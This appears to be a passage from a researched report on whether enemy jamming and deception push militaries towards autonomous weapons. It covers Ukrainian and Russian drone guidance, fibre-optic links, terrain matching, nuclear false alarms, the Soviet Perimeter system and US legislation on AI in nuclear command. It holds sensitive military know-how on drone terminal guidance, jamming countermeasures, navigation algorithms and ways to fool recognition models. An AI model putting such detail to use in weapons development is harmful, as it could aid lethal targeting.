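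A military enemy could exploit this by sending false missile tracks towards a ship until the crew turned down the warnings, and then firing a real missile. Smith and colleagues estimate that a high-end set of transmitting equipment could cost under $15,000, though an attacker would need much more to surround an aircraft with false traffic over a large area. Lieutenant General O'Brien's fear that an enemy could paralyse American forces by injecting uncertainty therefore has some experimental support, at least for cockpit warnings.

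Operators who reject correct data can kill people even when no enemy has tried to deceive them. Kahn and colleagues cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and relied on their own mistaken judgment.

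Crews can keep using more of their equipment if they can tell exactly which signal is false. The landing system in the Oxford tests used one beam for height and another for direction, and the researchers had falsified only the height beam. Eight pilots worked this out and flew their next approach with the direction beam alone. The 11 who couldn't identify the problem precisely gave up both beams.

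## What jamming did to human control of drones in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine is the largest test so far of whether jamming pushes armies towards autonomy. Both sides steer small attack drones by radio, and each constantly jams the other's. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone sees through its camera and steers it into the target by hand. Ukrainian companies were making 4.5 million FPV drones a year in 2025, according to Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, an Australian Army study based on 38 interviews.

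Jamming has led both sides to let onboard software control the final stage of many attacks and do much of the navigation on longer flights. People still choose most targets, but there are reported exceptions.

### The last few hundred metres

CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study of the war up to about the end of 2024, describes large Russian jammers that cover wide areas and portable ones that protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres.

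A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour takes 12 to 18 seconds to travel from the edge of such a bubble to the target. A truck driving at 40 kilometres an hour moves 130 to 200 metres in that time, so a drone that has lost its pilot's commands and flies straight on will miss it.

Jamming may also block the pilot's video feed. *Eyewitness to war* describes Schwennesen's visit to a Ukrainian drone workshop in January 2026, where an engineer explained that Russian jammers try to blind the pilot with static, not to seize the drone. Most FPV drones near the front send analogue video, which is cheap and fast but easy to detect and jam.

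### Locking on before the jamming starts

Terminal guidance gets round a small jammer because the pilot chooses the target from outside the bubble. With the VGI-9, which drone manufacturers described to CSIS as one of the most widely used systems, an attack goes like this:

1. Before the mission, the pilot enters a PIN code, so that Russian troops who capture the drone can't use its targeting.
2. The pilot flies towards the target, watching the video and a reading of how badly jamming is affecting the link.
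3. If the drone runs into jamming on the way, the pilot turns on a "cruise control" that holds its height, speed and direction until it comes out the other side.
4. The pilot finds a target and locks on.
5. The software steers the drone into the target. The pilot can still make small corrections if the link works.

The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, uses two main algorithms for the last step. One follows the target from frame to frame and the other flies the drone, while a neural network keeps redrawing the target's outline.

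The distance at which the pilot can lock on is critical. CSIS reports that target recognition used to work from about 300 metres, which left no room to lock on outside the range of a 300-metre jammer. By the time of its study, the average in combat was 1 kilometre. A drone flying at 60 kilometres an hour takes 42 seconds to cover the extra 700 metres, which gives the pilot time to choose a target and lock on before the jamming begins. To jam as strongly at 1 kilometre as at 300 metres, the defender would need about 11 times the power.

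NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of a Fourth Law drone that flies the last 500 metres by itself. The pilot picked out a car that an employee was driving along a dirt road, saw a red flash confirming the lock, and let go of the control stick. The drone followed the car. The head of the test team said people select the targets.

Russian forces reportedly intercepted the video from a similar drone in combat. According to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage*, the drone lost its signal several times on the way. Its display then showed for about six seconds that it was waiting for target confirmation, before changing from "Aim" to "Attacking".

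This method fails if the drone loses its link before it is close enough to lock on. The software also can't reliably aim at a weak point in a tank's armour.

### Hit rates with and without guidance

The published figures suggest that onboard guidance makes a large difference:

| Source of the figure | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS, overall estimate | About 10–20% | About 70–80% |
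| Front-line operators interviewed by CSIS | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for highly skilled pilots | No figure |
| Ukrainian official, July 2024 | 30–50% for most units, as low as 10% for new pilots | About 80%, as a prediction |

The last row comes from Reuters' *Ukraine’s AI drones are now actively deployed in combat*. None of these figures comes from a controlled comparison. CSIS relied on interviews with officials and manufacturers, who have reasons to favour high numbers. NORDA Dynamics, a Ukrainian maker of guidance software, told Reuters that jamming around valuable targets sometimes prevented visual confirmation of a strike. The company had sold more than 15,000 units. It was certain of three destroyed tanks and reported many hits on supply targets.

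The hit rate also depends on whether it counts every drone launched or only those that lock on. If 100 drones take off, 50 get close enough to lock on and 40 hit, the manufacturer can report a hit rate of 80 per cent, although the unit that launched them gets 40 hits from 100 drones. That would still be at least twice CSIS's estimate for unguided drones. CSIS also reports that a target can often be hit with one or two guided drones, when it used to take eight or nine drones.

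Jamming explains only part of the improvement. The official who spoke to Reuters called jamming the main problem, but guidance also makes up for poor piloting, hills and fast-moving targets. CSIS found that soldiers could learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. So Ukraine would have had some reason to buy the software even if Russia had no jammers.

### How far guidance has spread

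The Fourth Law's module, which includes a camera and a small computer, cost only about $50 to $100 according to CSIS, but few drones had anything like it in 2024. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones that year, about 0.5 per cent of the nearly 2 million it built. NORDA's 15,000 units would have equipped about 0.4 per cent of the 4 million drones Ukraine said it could make in a year.

The share is probably much higher now, but nobody appears to have published a figure for late 2026. In July, Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's newest drones don't need Starlink* described a "growing share" of strike drones with onboard AI but gave no number. Dozens of military units use The Fourth Law's autonomous drone, according to NPR.

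Price can't be the main obstacle. Kryzhanivska (2026), in *Ukraine Drone Brief*, reported on 14 November that Ukraine had allocated around 30 billion euros for 9 million drones in 2026. A $100 module for each would cost $900 million, or roughly 3 per cent of that budget. Installation takes more effort. CSIS found that fitting one company's kit to a new type of drone could take several weeks to a month, because each design needed manual adjustment.

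Autonomy is also reaching ground robots, where CSIS had found little practical work on autonomous navigation. Militarnyi's *TENCORE’s Autonomous AI KIT Module Enables Over 30% Savings in UGVs* (2026) reports that the company TENCORE is moving towards mass production of an autonomy module for these robots. The claimed savings of over 30 per cent come from combat units' statistics, but the figure also helps TENCORE sell the module.

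### Navigation by looking at the ground

Locking on doesn't help a drone that must first fly 100 kilometres without satellite navigation or contact with its operator. Instead, the drone can use terrain matching, as the Storm Shadow missile does. The method has four steps:

1. Before launch, the crew loads satellite images of the route.
2. During the flight, a camera photographs the ground below.
3. Software compares the photograph with different parts of the stored map.
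4. The best match gives the drone's position, and the autopilot corrects its course.

In the simplest version, the software slides the photograph over the map and calculates a mismatch score for each position:

D(u, v) = sum over all pixels of (photograph − map)²

Here u and v are the distances by which the software has shifted the photograph east and north, and the lowest D marks the most likely position. The software doesn't have to search the whole map, because if the drone's estimate of its movement is off by 2 per cent, the error after 10 kilometres is only 200 metres.

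Brightness changes with the weather and the season, so it helps to match features that last. Ukraine's defence ministry says its drones look for roads, rivers and the shape of the land, according to Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare*. American Tomahawk missiles already used a form of this technique in the 1980s, as Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN (2026) point out in *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ* ("Russia's autonomous long-range weapons"), a Ukrainian investigation.

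*When The Russians Jam, Ukraine's Best Strike Drones Navigate By Themselves* (Axe, 2026) describes terrain matching as a backup on the medium-range drones of Ukraine's special forces. It takes over when weather, hills or jamming cuts off the operator. Drones that fly into Russia need it more, because they must cross a strip of jamming about 60 kilometres wide along the border. At 150 kilometres an hour, the crossing takes 24 minutes, which is far too long for a drone that can only hold a steady course.

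The Lyutyi, a long-range drone, has reportedly carried out up to 80 per cent of the successful attacks on Russian oil refineries. It uses automation and manual control in the opposite order from an FPV drone. It can fly parts of the route by itself, but CSIS describes the final approach as mainly manual. Ukrainian officials declined to explain how the operators stay in contact with the drone. Planners choose the refinery beforehand and write a mission plan of 15 to 20 pages, so the drone does not have to choose a target.

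### Who chooses the target

*Mapping the MilTech War* (Kostiuk, Patiuk and colleagues, February 2026) found that AI at the front mostly handled terminal guidance, route correction and tracking, while people kept control of lethal decisions. Two Ukrainian systems make that division less clear.

The first is the Hornet, an American-designed drone that finds targets for its operator to approve. A human is still in the loop, but may only be able to choose from what the software has noticed. The second is a group of "middle strike" drones that attack up to 200 kilometres behind the front. According to the ministry, an operator flies the drone to a chosen area, where software takes over, recognises military equipment, marks a target and puts the drone into a dive. The ministry doesn't mention anyone approving the individual target. If nobody does, and the operator hasn't already selected that group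 of vehicles, the drone is an autonomous weapon under the American definition.

The clearest reported exceptions are Russian, though the accounts come from Ukraine. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) reports that Ukrainian investigators found an Nvidia computer module and unencrypted object-recognition software in the wreckage. The code can show which objects the software was built to recognize, but it is weaker evidence that no person picked the target, because the same software could suggest targets to an operator. A readable model would also help Ukraine create patterns that fool it. Ukrainian developers encrypt their own software partly to make copying harder.

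Molfar and AIN write that Russian drones and missiles can lock on automatically and continue after losing their link. They cite Ukrainian intelligence for the claim that some also search for and choose targets. Kryzhanivska reports in the 5 December issue of her newsletter that Russia struck Kyiv on 2 December with autonomously guided drones. Such systems can run on a single-board computer costing about $100.

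Jamming these drones over a city may not protect the people below. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said that under the standard program a jammed drone keeps looking for a target while it has fuel, and that another program makes it strike anywhere. *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей на базі ШІ* ("Russia increasingly strikes Kyiv with drones that use AI to detect targets"; Vlasti.net, 2026) quotes him from a Financial Times report. On 3 December a Russian jet-powered drone hit a shopping centre in Kyiv and killed at least four people. It is unclear whether software or an operator chose the building, or whether jamming had sent the drone off course.

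The table shows how the work is divided and what each drone does without its link:

| Drone | What the machine does | What people do | If the link fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary FPV | Keeps itself stable at most | Fly it into the target | It usually misses or crashes |
| FPV with terminal guidance | Tracks the target and flies the last stretch | Fly it into range and choose the target | It continues if it has locked on |
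| Lyutyi | Flies parts of the route | Choose the target and guide most final approaches | It can continue along parts of the planned route |
| Hornet | Finds targets and homes in | Approve the target | It can continue towards an approved target |
| Some Russian long-range drones, by Ukrainian accounts | Navigates, chooses a target and attacks | Launch it | It keeps searching or strikes anywhere |

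### Ways to keep the pilot in control

The most direct answer to jamming is to control the drone through an optical fibre. The drone unwinds the fibre from a spool as it flies, and commands and video travel along it as light, so there is no radio signal for the enemy to jam or detect.

Beskrestnov first documented Russian fibre-optic drones on 7 March 2024, and Ukrainian forces copied them a week later, according to Molloy. One of Molloy's interviewees said that his company had built such a drone in 2022, but that 500 metres of cable then cost $1,000; at that price, 20 kilometres would have cost $40,000. Manufacturers later expanded production, and by January 2026 the drones typically flew 15 to 25 kilometres. Some have since reached 40 to 50 kilometres, and Russia is reportedly working towards 65.

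Fibre also lets a pilot fly a drone down a stairwell or into a basement, where a radio signal would fade. But the spool adds weight, so the drone can carry less explosive and is slower and harder to handle. If the cable breaks, the drone stops working. In the woods of Russia's Kursk region, Russian pilots had to fly slowly to avoid snagging the cable, and Ukrainian soldiers shot the drones down with shotguns.

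Better radios have helped too. With frequency hopping, the drone and its controller keep switching channels in a shared sequence. A jammer that blocks 10 of 100 channels destroys only about a tenth of the messages, which the link can usually survive. Operators have also spread across the spectrum. In 2023 most drones used bands around 868 and 915 megahertz, but by 2025 they used frequencies from about 300 to 1,200 megahertz. A jammer that once covered 40 megahertz and now has to spread the same power over 900 is 22.5 times weaker on each frequency.

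Some early failures were due more to poor radios than to remote control itself. The American company Skydio told CSIS that Russian jamming defeated its older X2 drone because the drone couldn't change frequency. Schwennesen concludes that interference with control links has not disabled Ukraine's fleet of small drones, although video remains vulnerable.

A second drone can extend the link by relaying signals over a hill, and some drones connect through mobile phone networks. According to Schwennesen, such networks helped Ukraine control the drones in Operation Spiderweb from thousands of kilometres away. Other drones use Starlink, the American satellite internet service. Russia has a Starlink jammer that Beskrestnov estimates costs $1.5 million and could cover 20 square kilometres. A circle of that size is 5 kilometres across, so Russia would need about 20 jammers, at $30 million, to protect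 100 kilometres of road. The jammers are also easy to locate because they transmit so much power, and a Ukrainian regiment has hit two.

A satellite link can fail without any jamming. In February 2026 Starlink cut off thousands of terminals that Russian forces were using. In November, according to Kryzhanivska's report at the time, new speed limits on Starshield, a related service, caused every Ukrainian mission that relied on it to fail after three days. A country that depends on a foreign company to link its drones to human operators therefore has another reason to want drones that can operate without that link.

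### Whether jamming forces autonomy

Drone crews had ways to counter jamming other than autonomy. Ukrainian crews first added signal amplifiers and better antennas, then moved to new frequencies, and both sides adopted fibre-optic control links on a large scale. Jamming was already severe in 2024, but onboard AI was still rare. Schwennesen expects FPV drones with analogue video to keep dominating the front line.

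A cable can't reach a refinery 1,250 kilometres away, so a drone sent there needs a satellite or mobile network, or it must navigate alone. Even if it navigates alone, a person can choose the target before launch because a refinery doesn't move. Near the front, a pilot can choose a moving tank from outside the jamming bubble.

The pressure to let the drone choose its target is strongest when the targets are moving vehicles far behind the front. Operators cannot know before launch where a truck will be two hours later, and the link may be down when the drone finds it. The Hornet and the middle-strike drones search for targets in this area.

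Ukraine also has a shortage of soldiers, which gives it a reason for autonomy unrelated to jamming. But replacing soldiers with machines doesn't always mean giving up human control. In December 2024, Ukraine attacked Russian positions near the village of Lyptsi without infantry, using dozens of ground robots and FPV drones that people controlled remotely.

### If deception became common

Most of these countermeasures are designed to overcome noise. Schwennesen observed that Russian forces are far better at jamming control links than at systematically spoofing them, even though an enemy could in theory predict and imitate the frequency-hopping sequence. Kostiuk and colleagues describe a shift towards spoofing satellite navigation in response to improved Russian receivers, which suggests that Ukraine is doing much of it.

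If false commands became common, pilots would need stronger authentication or fibre-optic cable, which resists both jamming and spoofing. Drones could still navigate by terrain matching if the enemy faked satellite signals. Autonomous drones would have a bigger problem if the enemy deceived their cameras.

Russian forces have started painting zebra stripes on vehicles, apparently to confuse recognition models. The stripes should do little against a drone whose pilot has already locked on, and their strong contrast might make the vehicle easier to track. The risk is to drones that have to recognise a vehicle on their own. Ukraine's defence ministry says its software can distinguish real equipment from decoys by shape, surface texture and heat, but gives no error rate. CSIS also says AI can counter decoys, but adds that decoys confuse both algorithms and human operators.

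The earlier model of remote and autonomous weapons shows how the choice between fibre and autonomy could change, if broken cables take the place of jamming. Suppose that 20 of every 100 fibre-optic drones fail because of their cables, and that pilots correct half of all deceptions:

| How often deception works | Fibre-optic drones | Autonomous drones |
|---|---|---|
| 10% of the time | 76 hits, 4 errors | 90 hits, 10 errors |
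| 50% of the time | 60 hits, 20 errors | 50 hits, 50 errors |

The fibre-optic drones score more hits once deception works more than a third of the time. But if pilots never spot the deception, the fibre-optic drones always score fewer hits.

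## Spoofing, hacking and human control of nuclear weapons

In Ukraine, both armies accept some risk that a self-steering drone will hit the wrong target. Governments are far more cautious about nuclear weapons, because one mistake could kill millions and nobody can recall a missile after launch. An enemy might fake a warning or forge an order, which is one argument for keeping people in charge. But an enemy might also kill a country's leaders or cut their communications before they can order retaliation, and this fear led the Soviet Union to partly automate retaliation.

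### From a sensor to a launch order

*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, described how American early warning worked at the time. Satellites detected the heat of a missile's motor soon after launch, and ground radars tracked the missile some minutes later. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts, including one at the Pentagon and one belonging to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the nuclear bombers and land-based missiles.

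Officers evaluated suspicious data in up to three conferences. Duty officers held the first. If NORAD's commander saw a possible threat, a second brought in senior officers such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A third would have included the president. In principle, an enemy could interfere at every stage:

| Stage | What normally happens | What an enemy could try |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites | Detect the heat of missile motors | Imitate the heat or blind the sensors |
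| Radars | Track the missiles | Create false echoes or jam the radar |
| Computers and links | Analyse the data and pass on the results | Insert false data or delete real data |
| Conferences | Officers compare the evidence and advise the president | Send false alarms until officers stop believing them |
| Launch order | Crews check the codes and launch | Forge an order or block a real one |

Officers have little time to detect a deception. A land-based Soviet missile would have taken about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one launched from a submarine would have taken less.

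Officers also have to deal with many harmless alerts. Between January 1979 and June 1980, they held 3,703 routine conferences about events that posed no threat and another 147 about detections that might have been threats. Only four cases reached the second stage, and none reached the president's conference.

### Security reasons and moral reasons

The security argument for human control is that warning data may be false, and a person can compare it with other evidence before anyone does something irreversible. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, argued in 1980 that "human safeguards" would keep a false warning from leading to disaster, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). Brown was discussing faulty computers, but his argument also applies to hacked ones. Chatham House, a British policy institute, also finds a reliance on people as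 gatekeepers in its studies of past nuclear incidents.

Two scholars of nuclear command were less confident than Brown. Scott Sagan argued that the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 could have been more dangerous during a crisis or a Soviet missile test, and that officials blamed cheap parts for problems in the design of the whole system. Bruce Blair thought that American plans to launch missiles while under attack had weakened an older safeguard of first confirming that an attack was really happening, which people can do only if the plan gives them time.

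Other arguments for human control do not depend on the risk of deception. Senator Slotkin's office's *AI Guardrails Act 1 Pager* (2026) argues that some decisions must stay with people "regardless of the merits" of AI. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand wants humans to make these decisions because machines cannot be held accountable. Another argument is constitutional, since the authority to order a nuclear attack in the United States belongs to an elected president.

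These reasons would still apply to an AI that nobody could fool, whereas the security argument would not. But the security argument calls for human involvement at more stages. If the aim is only to keep a person accountable, it may be enough for the president to give the order. Catching an enemy's deception also requires people to check the warning that the president receives.

### Three false alarms

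Three well-known cases show how people caught false warnings:

| Date | What the machines reported | Probable cause | What people checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 November 1979 | A massive Soviet missile attack | Data from a simulated attack | Radar sites, which had detected nothing |
| 3 June 1980 | Soviet missiles, in numbers that kept changing | A faulty chip | Data directly from the sensors, and other command posts' screens |
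| 26 September 1983 | Five American missiles | Sunlight reflected off clouds | Ground radars, and whether such a small attack made sense |

In 1979, screens showed 1,400 missiles approaching North America, according to documents later released by the National Security Archive. The system automatically sent the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, according to a memorandum for the president. Ten fighters took off, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him. The radar sites reported no attack, and relations with Moscow were calm enough for staff to be sceptical from the start, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*.

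Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, later said he was a minute away from calling the president to report 2,200 missiles. Notes his assistant made at the time have since cast doubt on his account.

Engineers were testing software that simulated an attack, and the data somehow reached the live displays. Many accounts say instead that a technician loaded a training tape by mistake, but the National Security Archive disputes this. NORAD's commander admitted that nobody could reproduce the failure. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but there was no money for it.

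The 1980 false alarm began at 2:26 a.m., when a screen at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed more. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the command posts to check its links, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. A faulty 46-cent chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, so a screen could show 2 missiles or 200.

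SAC's officers telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. They still ordered bomber crews to start their engines, in case the aircraft had to escape. According to Hart and Goldwater, the command posts concluded within minutes that the data was wrong, for three reasons:

- The satellites and radars had detected no missiles.
- The numbers didn't follow the pattern of a real attack.
- Different command posts had different numbers.

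SAC could make the first check because the satellites and one type of radar sent their data to it directly as well as through NORAD. NORAD couldn't see what its own equipment was sending to the others, so engineers later added a display that showed it. They also added error checks and changed the test message so that it no longer resembled a real warning.

In 1983 a new Soviet satellite system falsely reported the launch of five American missiles. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that the sun, the satellite and an American missile base in Montana happened to line up. High clouds probably reflected sunlight into the satellite's heat sensors. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. He also distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing unusual,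 according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using another satellite to watch the same bases from a different angle, so that sunlight could not blind both at once.

Petrov made a good decision under pressure, but the claim that he prevented a nuclear war is probably exaggerated. At least three levels of command stood above him, and Soviet plans at the time seem to have called for retaliation only after nuclear explosions on Soviet soil.

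### Why independent sensors matter

Real attacks are so rare that nearly all the alarms from even a very good sensor are false. Suppose officers receive 98 possible warnings a year, the average rate in 1979 and early 1980. Suppose also, using invented figures, that the chance of a real attack is 1 in 1,000 a year, and that each independent check confirms every real attack and wrongly confirms 1 false warning in 1,000.

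| Evidence | False warnings left per year | Chance that a remaining warning is real |
|---|---|---|
| First warning only | 98 | About 1 in 98,000 |
| One independent check agrees | 0.098 | About 1 per cent |
| Two independent checks agree | 0.000098 | About 91 per cent |

The calculation assumes that the satellite and radar checks are independent. Sunlight reflected off a cloud can look like missile exhaust to a satellite, but the cloud does not produce a missile's radar echo. An enemy who controls the computer that handles both sets of data can make them agree, which makes the second check useless.

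### What accidents can't show about deception

No enemy caused any of these alarms, so they are weaker evidence about deception than about malfunctions. The faulty chip produced random numbers, which is partly why officers recognised the error. A competent hacker would send every command post the same plausible data showing an attack. Petrov's reasoning would also fail against an enemy who knew it, who would fake several hundred missiles or start a real attack with five.

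The 1979 alarm came closest to a deception, because engineers had designed the data to look like a Soviet attack. It is encouraging that checking with the radar sites still worked, but nobody had tampered with the radars or the telephone lines. An enemy with months to prepare might have tampered with both.

A nuclear power has little reason to fake an attack by its own missiles, because the target might retaliate. It has more reason to hide a real attack, or to make the other side distrust its own warnings. A third country might want to fake an attack to provoke a war between two others. All three alarms were false, so they provide no evidence about whether people would notice a real attack that set off no warning.

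Officers recognised the bad data in 1980, but amid some confusion. An aircraft serving as the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off even after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat. Senators Hart and Goldwater asked whether the officers could have handled a real attack that followed the bad data. An enemy could use false alarms to keep officers busy or make them ignore the next warning, much as false collision warnings led airline pilots to turn the system down.

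### Perimeter and the fear of losing contact

An enemy could exploit human control over nuclear weapons by killing the leaders or cutting their communications in a surprise attack, because the surviving missiles might then never receive an order. A country that fears this can authorize other people to retaliate, or it can build a machine to pass on the order.

The Soviet Union built such a machine, called Perimeter, and Western writers often call it "Dead Hand". Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, explained how it worked:

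1. In a crisis, the general staff sends part of the launch codes to a special radio station, which switches the system on.
2. Equipment at the station checks whether it has lost contact with the general staff and whether nuclear weapons have exploded nearby.
3. If both have happened, the station sends a launch order to special rockets.
4. The rockets fly over the missile fields for about 30 minutes and broadcast the order.
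5. The nuclear missiles launch without any action by their local crews.

The basic design is fairly well documented. Blair interviewed Russians who had designed and operated the system, and American officials confirmed key details. American intelligence had tracked a test on 13 November 1984, when one rocket relayed an order to a long-range missile in Kazakhstan and the missile launched.

How much choice people had is less clear. Blair wrote that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else was automatic. The National Security Archive calls the system semi-automatic and describes a few officers in a bunker who could launch the rockets once the conditions were met. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group, describes one man with a launch button and mentions safeguards, but is cautious about whether the system exists. This matters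 for deception because an officer with a real choice could refuse to launch on doubtful evidence.

Perimeter's current condition is also uncertain. The retired Russian general Viktor Yesin has said that it still works and that Russia has improved it. Warrior Maven's *This Might Be Russia's Scariest Doomsday Weapon* says it is unclear what he meant by either claim.

Perimeter treats a loss of communication with commanders as evidence of an attack, so jamming would meet one of its two conditions for a launch. By contrast, jamming a drone that needs its operator's approval stops it from attacking. An enemy or hacker would still need to fake nuclear explosions to set Perimeter off, and the general staff would have to have switched the system on. False data is therefore unlikely to trigger it in peacetime, but in a crisis the system would already be on.

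The system could also make a false warning less dangerous. Leaders who are sure their country will retaliate even if they are killed have less reason to launch at the first alarm. They can wait for more evidence, which helped in 1979 and 1980.

The United States relied more on people. Blair wrote that from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, some American commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He presumed the arrangement was still in effect in 1993. These conditions closely resemble Perimeter's. A commander could question the evidence, but the president would no longer be making the decision.

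### What governments have promised

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Peru and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser noted that the two countries had never said this together before, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). China's official summary of the meeting made the same point, according to Dawn. But the statement is not a treaty and includes no way to verify compliance. It also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, not the warnings or analysis behind it.

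In 2022, the Pentagon promised that a person would take part in every action "critical to informing and executing" a president's orders to start or stop using nuclear weapons, according to techyes. "Informing" could cover early warning, but the quoted sentence doesn't define which actions are critical.

In a statement of policy in the defence act for fiscal year 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, Congress said that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. These include the checks on whether an order is genuine and the principle that carrying out a president's decision requires "positive human actions". Congress was also concerned that AI could make the country's most critical strategic assets easier to compromise, which is close to the security argument. Yet it welcomed AI in early warning networks. The campaign group Encode, which helped draft the section, confirms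 in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* that the section permits this use.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill of June 2026 would ban AI from any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026) describes this as essentially a ban on launching nuclear weapons with AI. The Arms Control Association points out that the bill wouldn't stop AI from choosing nuclear targets.

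As far as the public record shows, the ban is not yet law. A July vote to begin debate on the Senate bill failed with 50 in favour and 46 against, because it needed 60 (LegiScan, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, 2026). The House had passed its own defence bill by mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared it with the committee's version of the Senate bill, the only one then available.

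Senator Gillibrand's separate bill would ban AI from selecting nuclear targets or carrying out a launch, according to her office's *Gillibrand Introduces Groundbreaking New Bill* (2026). The bill would allow other uses of AI in nuclear command and control if a senior Pentagon official approved them in writing.

| Measure | Status | What it protects | AI in early warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden–Xi statement | Political promise | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Not mentioned |
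| Pentagon policy of 2022 | Policy | Actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions | Probably allowed, with a person involved in critical actions |
| Section 1638 | Law, as a statement of policy | Genuine orders and human action in carrying them out | Welcomed, with care |
| Senate committee's ban | Draft | The decision to launch or detonate | Not banned |
| Gillibrand's bill | Draft | Target selection and launch | Allowed with senior approval |

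### AI that shapes the decision

In IEEE Spectrum, Danks applies his doubts about human checks in surveillance to the intelligence behind a nuclear decision. He worries less about an attack on the decision-making system than about one that distorts what the decision-makers know. A president could therefore keep full control of the launch decision and still act on a warning corrupted by an enemy.

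Two plausible uses of AI illustrate the danger. In the first half of 1980, American officers held about 12 routine conferences a day on harmless events. An AI filter could save officers most of that work, but if an enemy had poisoned its training data, it might also discard the signs of a real launch before any officer saw them. Another AI system might combine satellite and radar data into a single threat score, which would be convenient but could hide the kind of disagreement between sources that exposed the false alarm in June 1980.

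Keeping AI out of early warning could also mean missing a chance to reduce false alarms. Computers were already classifying launches in 1983, and they mistook sunlight for missiles. A better model might have identified the reflection correctly, and Russian engineers have since collected years of data on such natural effects. Danks adds that requiring an AI to produce explanations may limit its performance, and that officers might not have time to read them.

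Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026), deals with these risks most directly. It would require officials to test high-consequence systems under enemy interference where feasible and to prepare fallback procedures in case those systems were compromised. It also counts poisoned data and supply-chain compromise as security incidents. But its minimum requirements don't include the safeguard that SAC's officers had in 1980, a separate feed from the sensors that they could compare with the processed warning.

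## Whether the fear has slowed delegation in practice

Articles by officers and letters from senators show that people worry about enemy interference, but not whether the worry has changed what any weapon may do by itself. The best evidence that it has would be a programme that a military cancelled, delayed or restricted, citing enemy jamming, hacking or deception, and that left the weapon with less autonomy. An army that encrypts a drone's data link or buys its chips from another country is responding to the same threat without limiting the drone's autonomy in choosing targets.

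Two well-documented cases each meet part of the test, which is whether a military reduced autonomy because it feared enemy interference. In 2003, after a Patriot had shot down a British jet, the US Army kept its launchers on standby so that a person had to act before any launch. This reduced the system's autonomy, but it followed an error by the system rather than enemy interference. Twenty years later, the United States stopped supplying Excalibur shells to Ukraine because so many missed under Russian jamming. That decision didn't reduce autonomy in choosing targets, because the shells had never chosen their own.

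A lack of public cases would be weak evidence that the fear has had no effect, because outsiders would struggle to learn of a refusal made in private. If officials had turned down five weapons for fear of deception, and the public had an independent 10 per cent chance of hearing about each one, there would be a 59 per cent chance (0.9⁵) that the public had heard of none of them.

### The record of senior reviews

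Such a refusal would most likely come from the senior review that Directive 3000.09 requires for some autonomous weapons, because the reviewing officials check how a weapon would cope with enemy action. But in March 2019, more than six years after the Pentagon created the review, a spokesperson said that "no weapon has been required to undergo the Senior Review", according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023).

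So the review itself cannot have stopped a weapon in those years, though the prospect of it may have discouraged officers from proposing one. Human Rights Watch quotes a simpler explanation from an earlier edition of a Congressional Research Service primer, which said that no weapon was known to have gone through the review because the United States was not known to be developing weapons of this type.

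Since 2023 the Pentagon has mostly declined to answer the question:

- In January 2023 an official told campaign groups that he could not comment on individual weapons.
- In August a senior Pentagon expert on autonomy told DefenseScoop, "We have started that process", but said the details were classified.
- In September a spokesperson again refused to discuss any particular weapon.
- In November a spokeswoman would not tell the Associated Press whether the Pentagon was formally assessing a fully autonomous lethal weapon, as Bajak (2023), in *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy*, reported.

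The expert's remark suggests that at least one weapon had entered the review by the summer of 2023, but it could also mean that officials were still deciding which weapons needed review. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service wrote that senior officials had still not publicly confirmed whether the United States had developed or was developing lethal autonomous weapons. No later count of reviews appears to be public.

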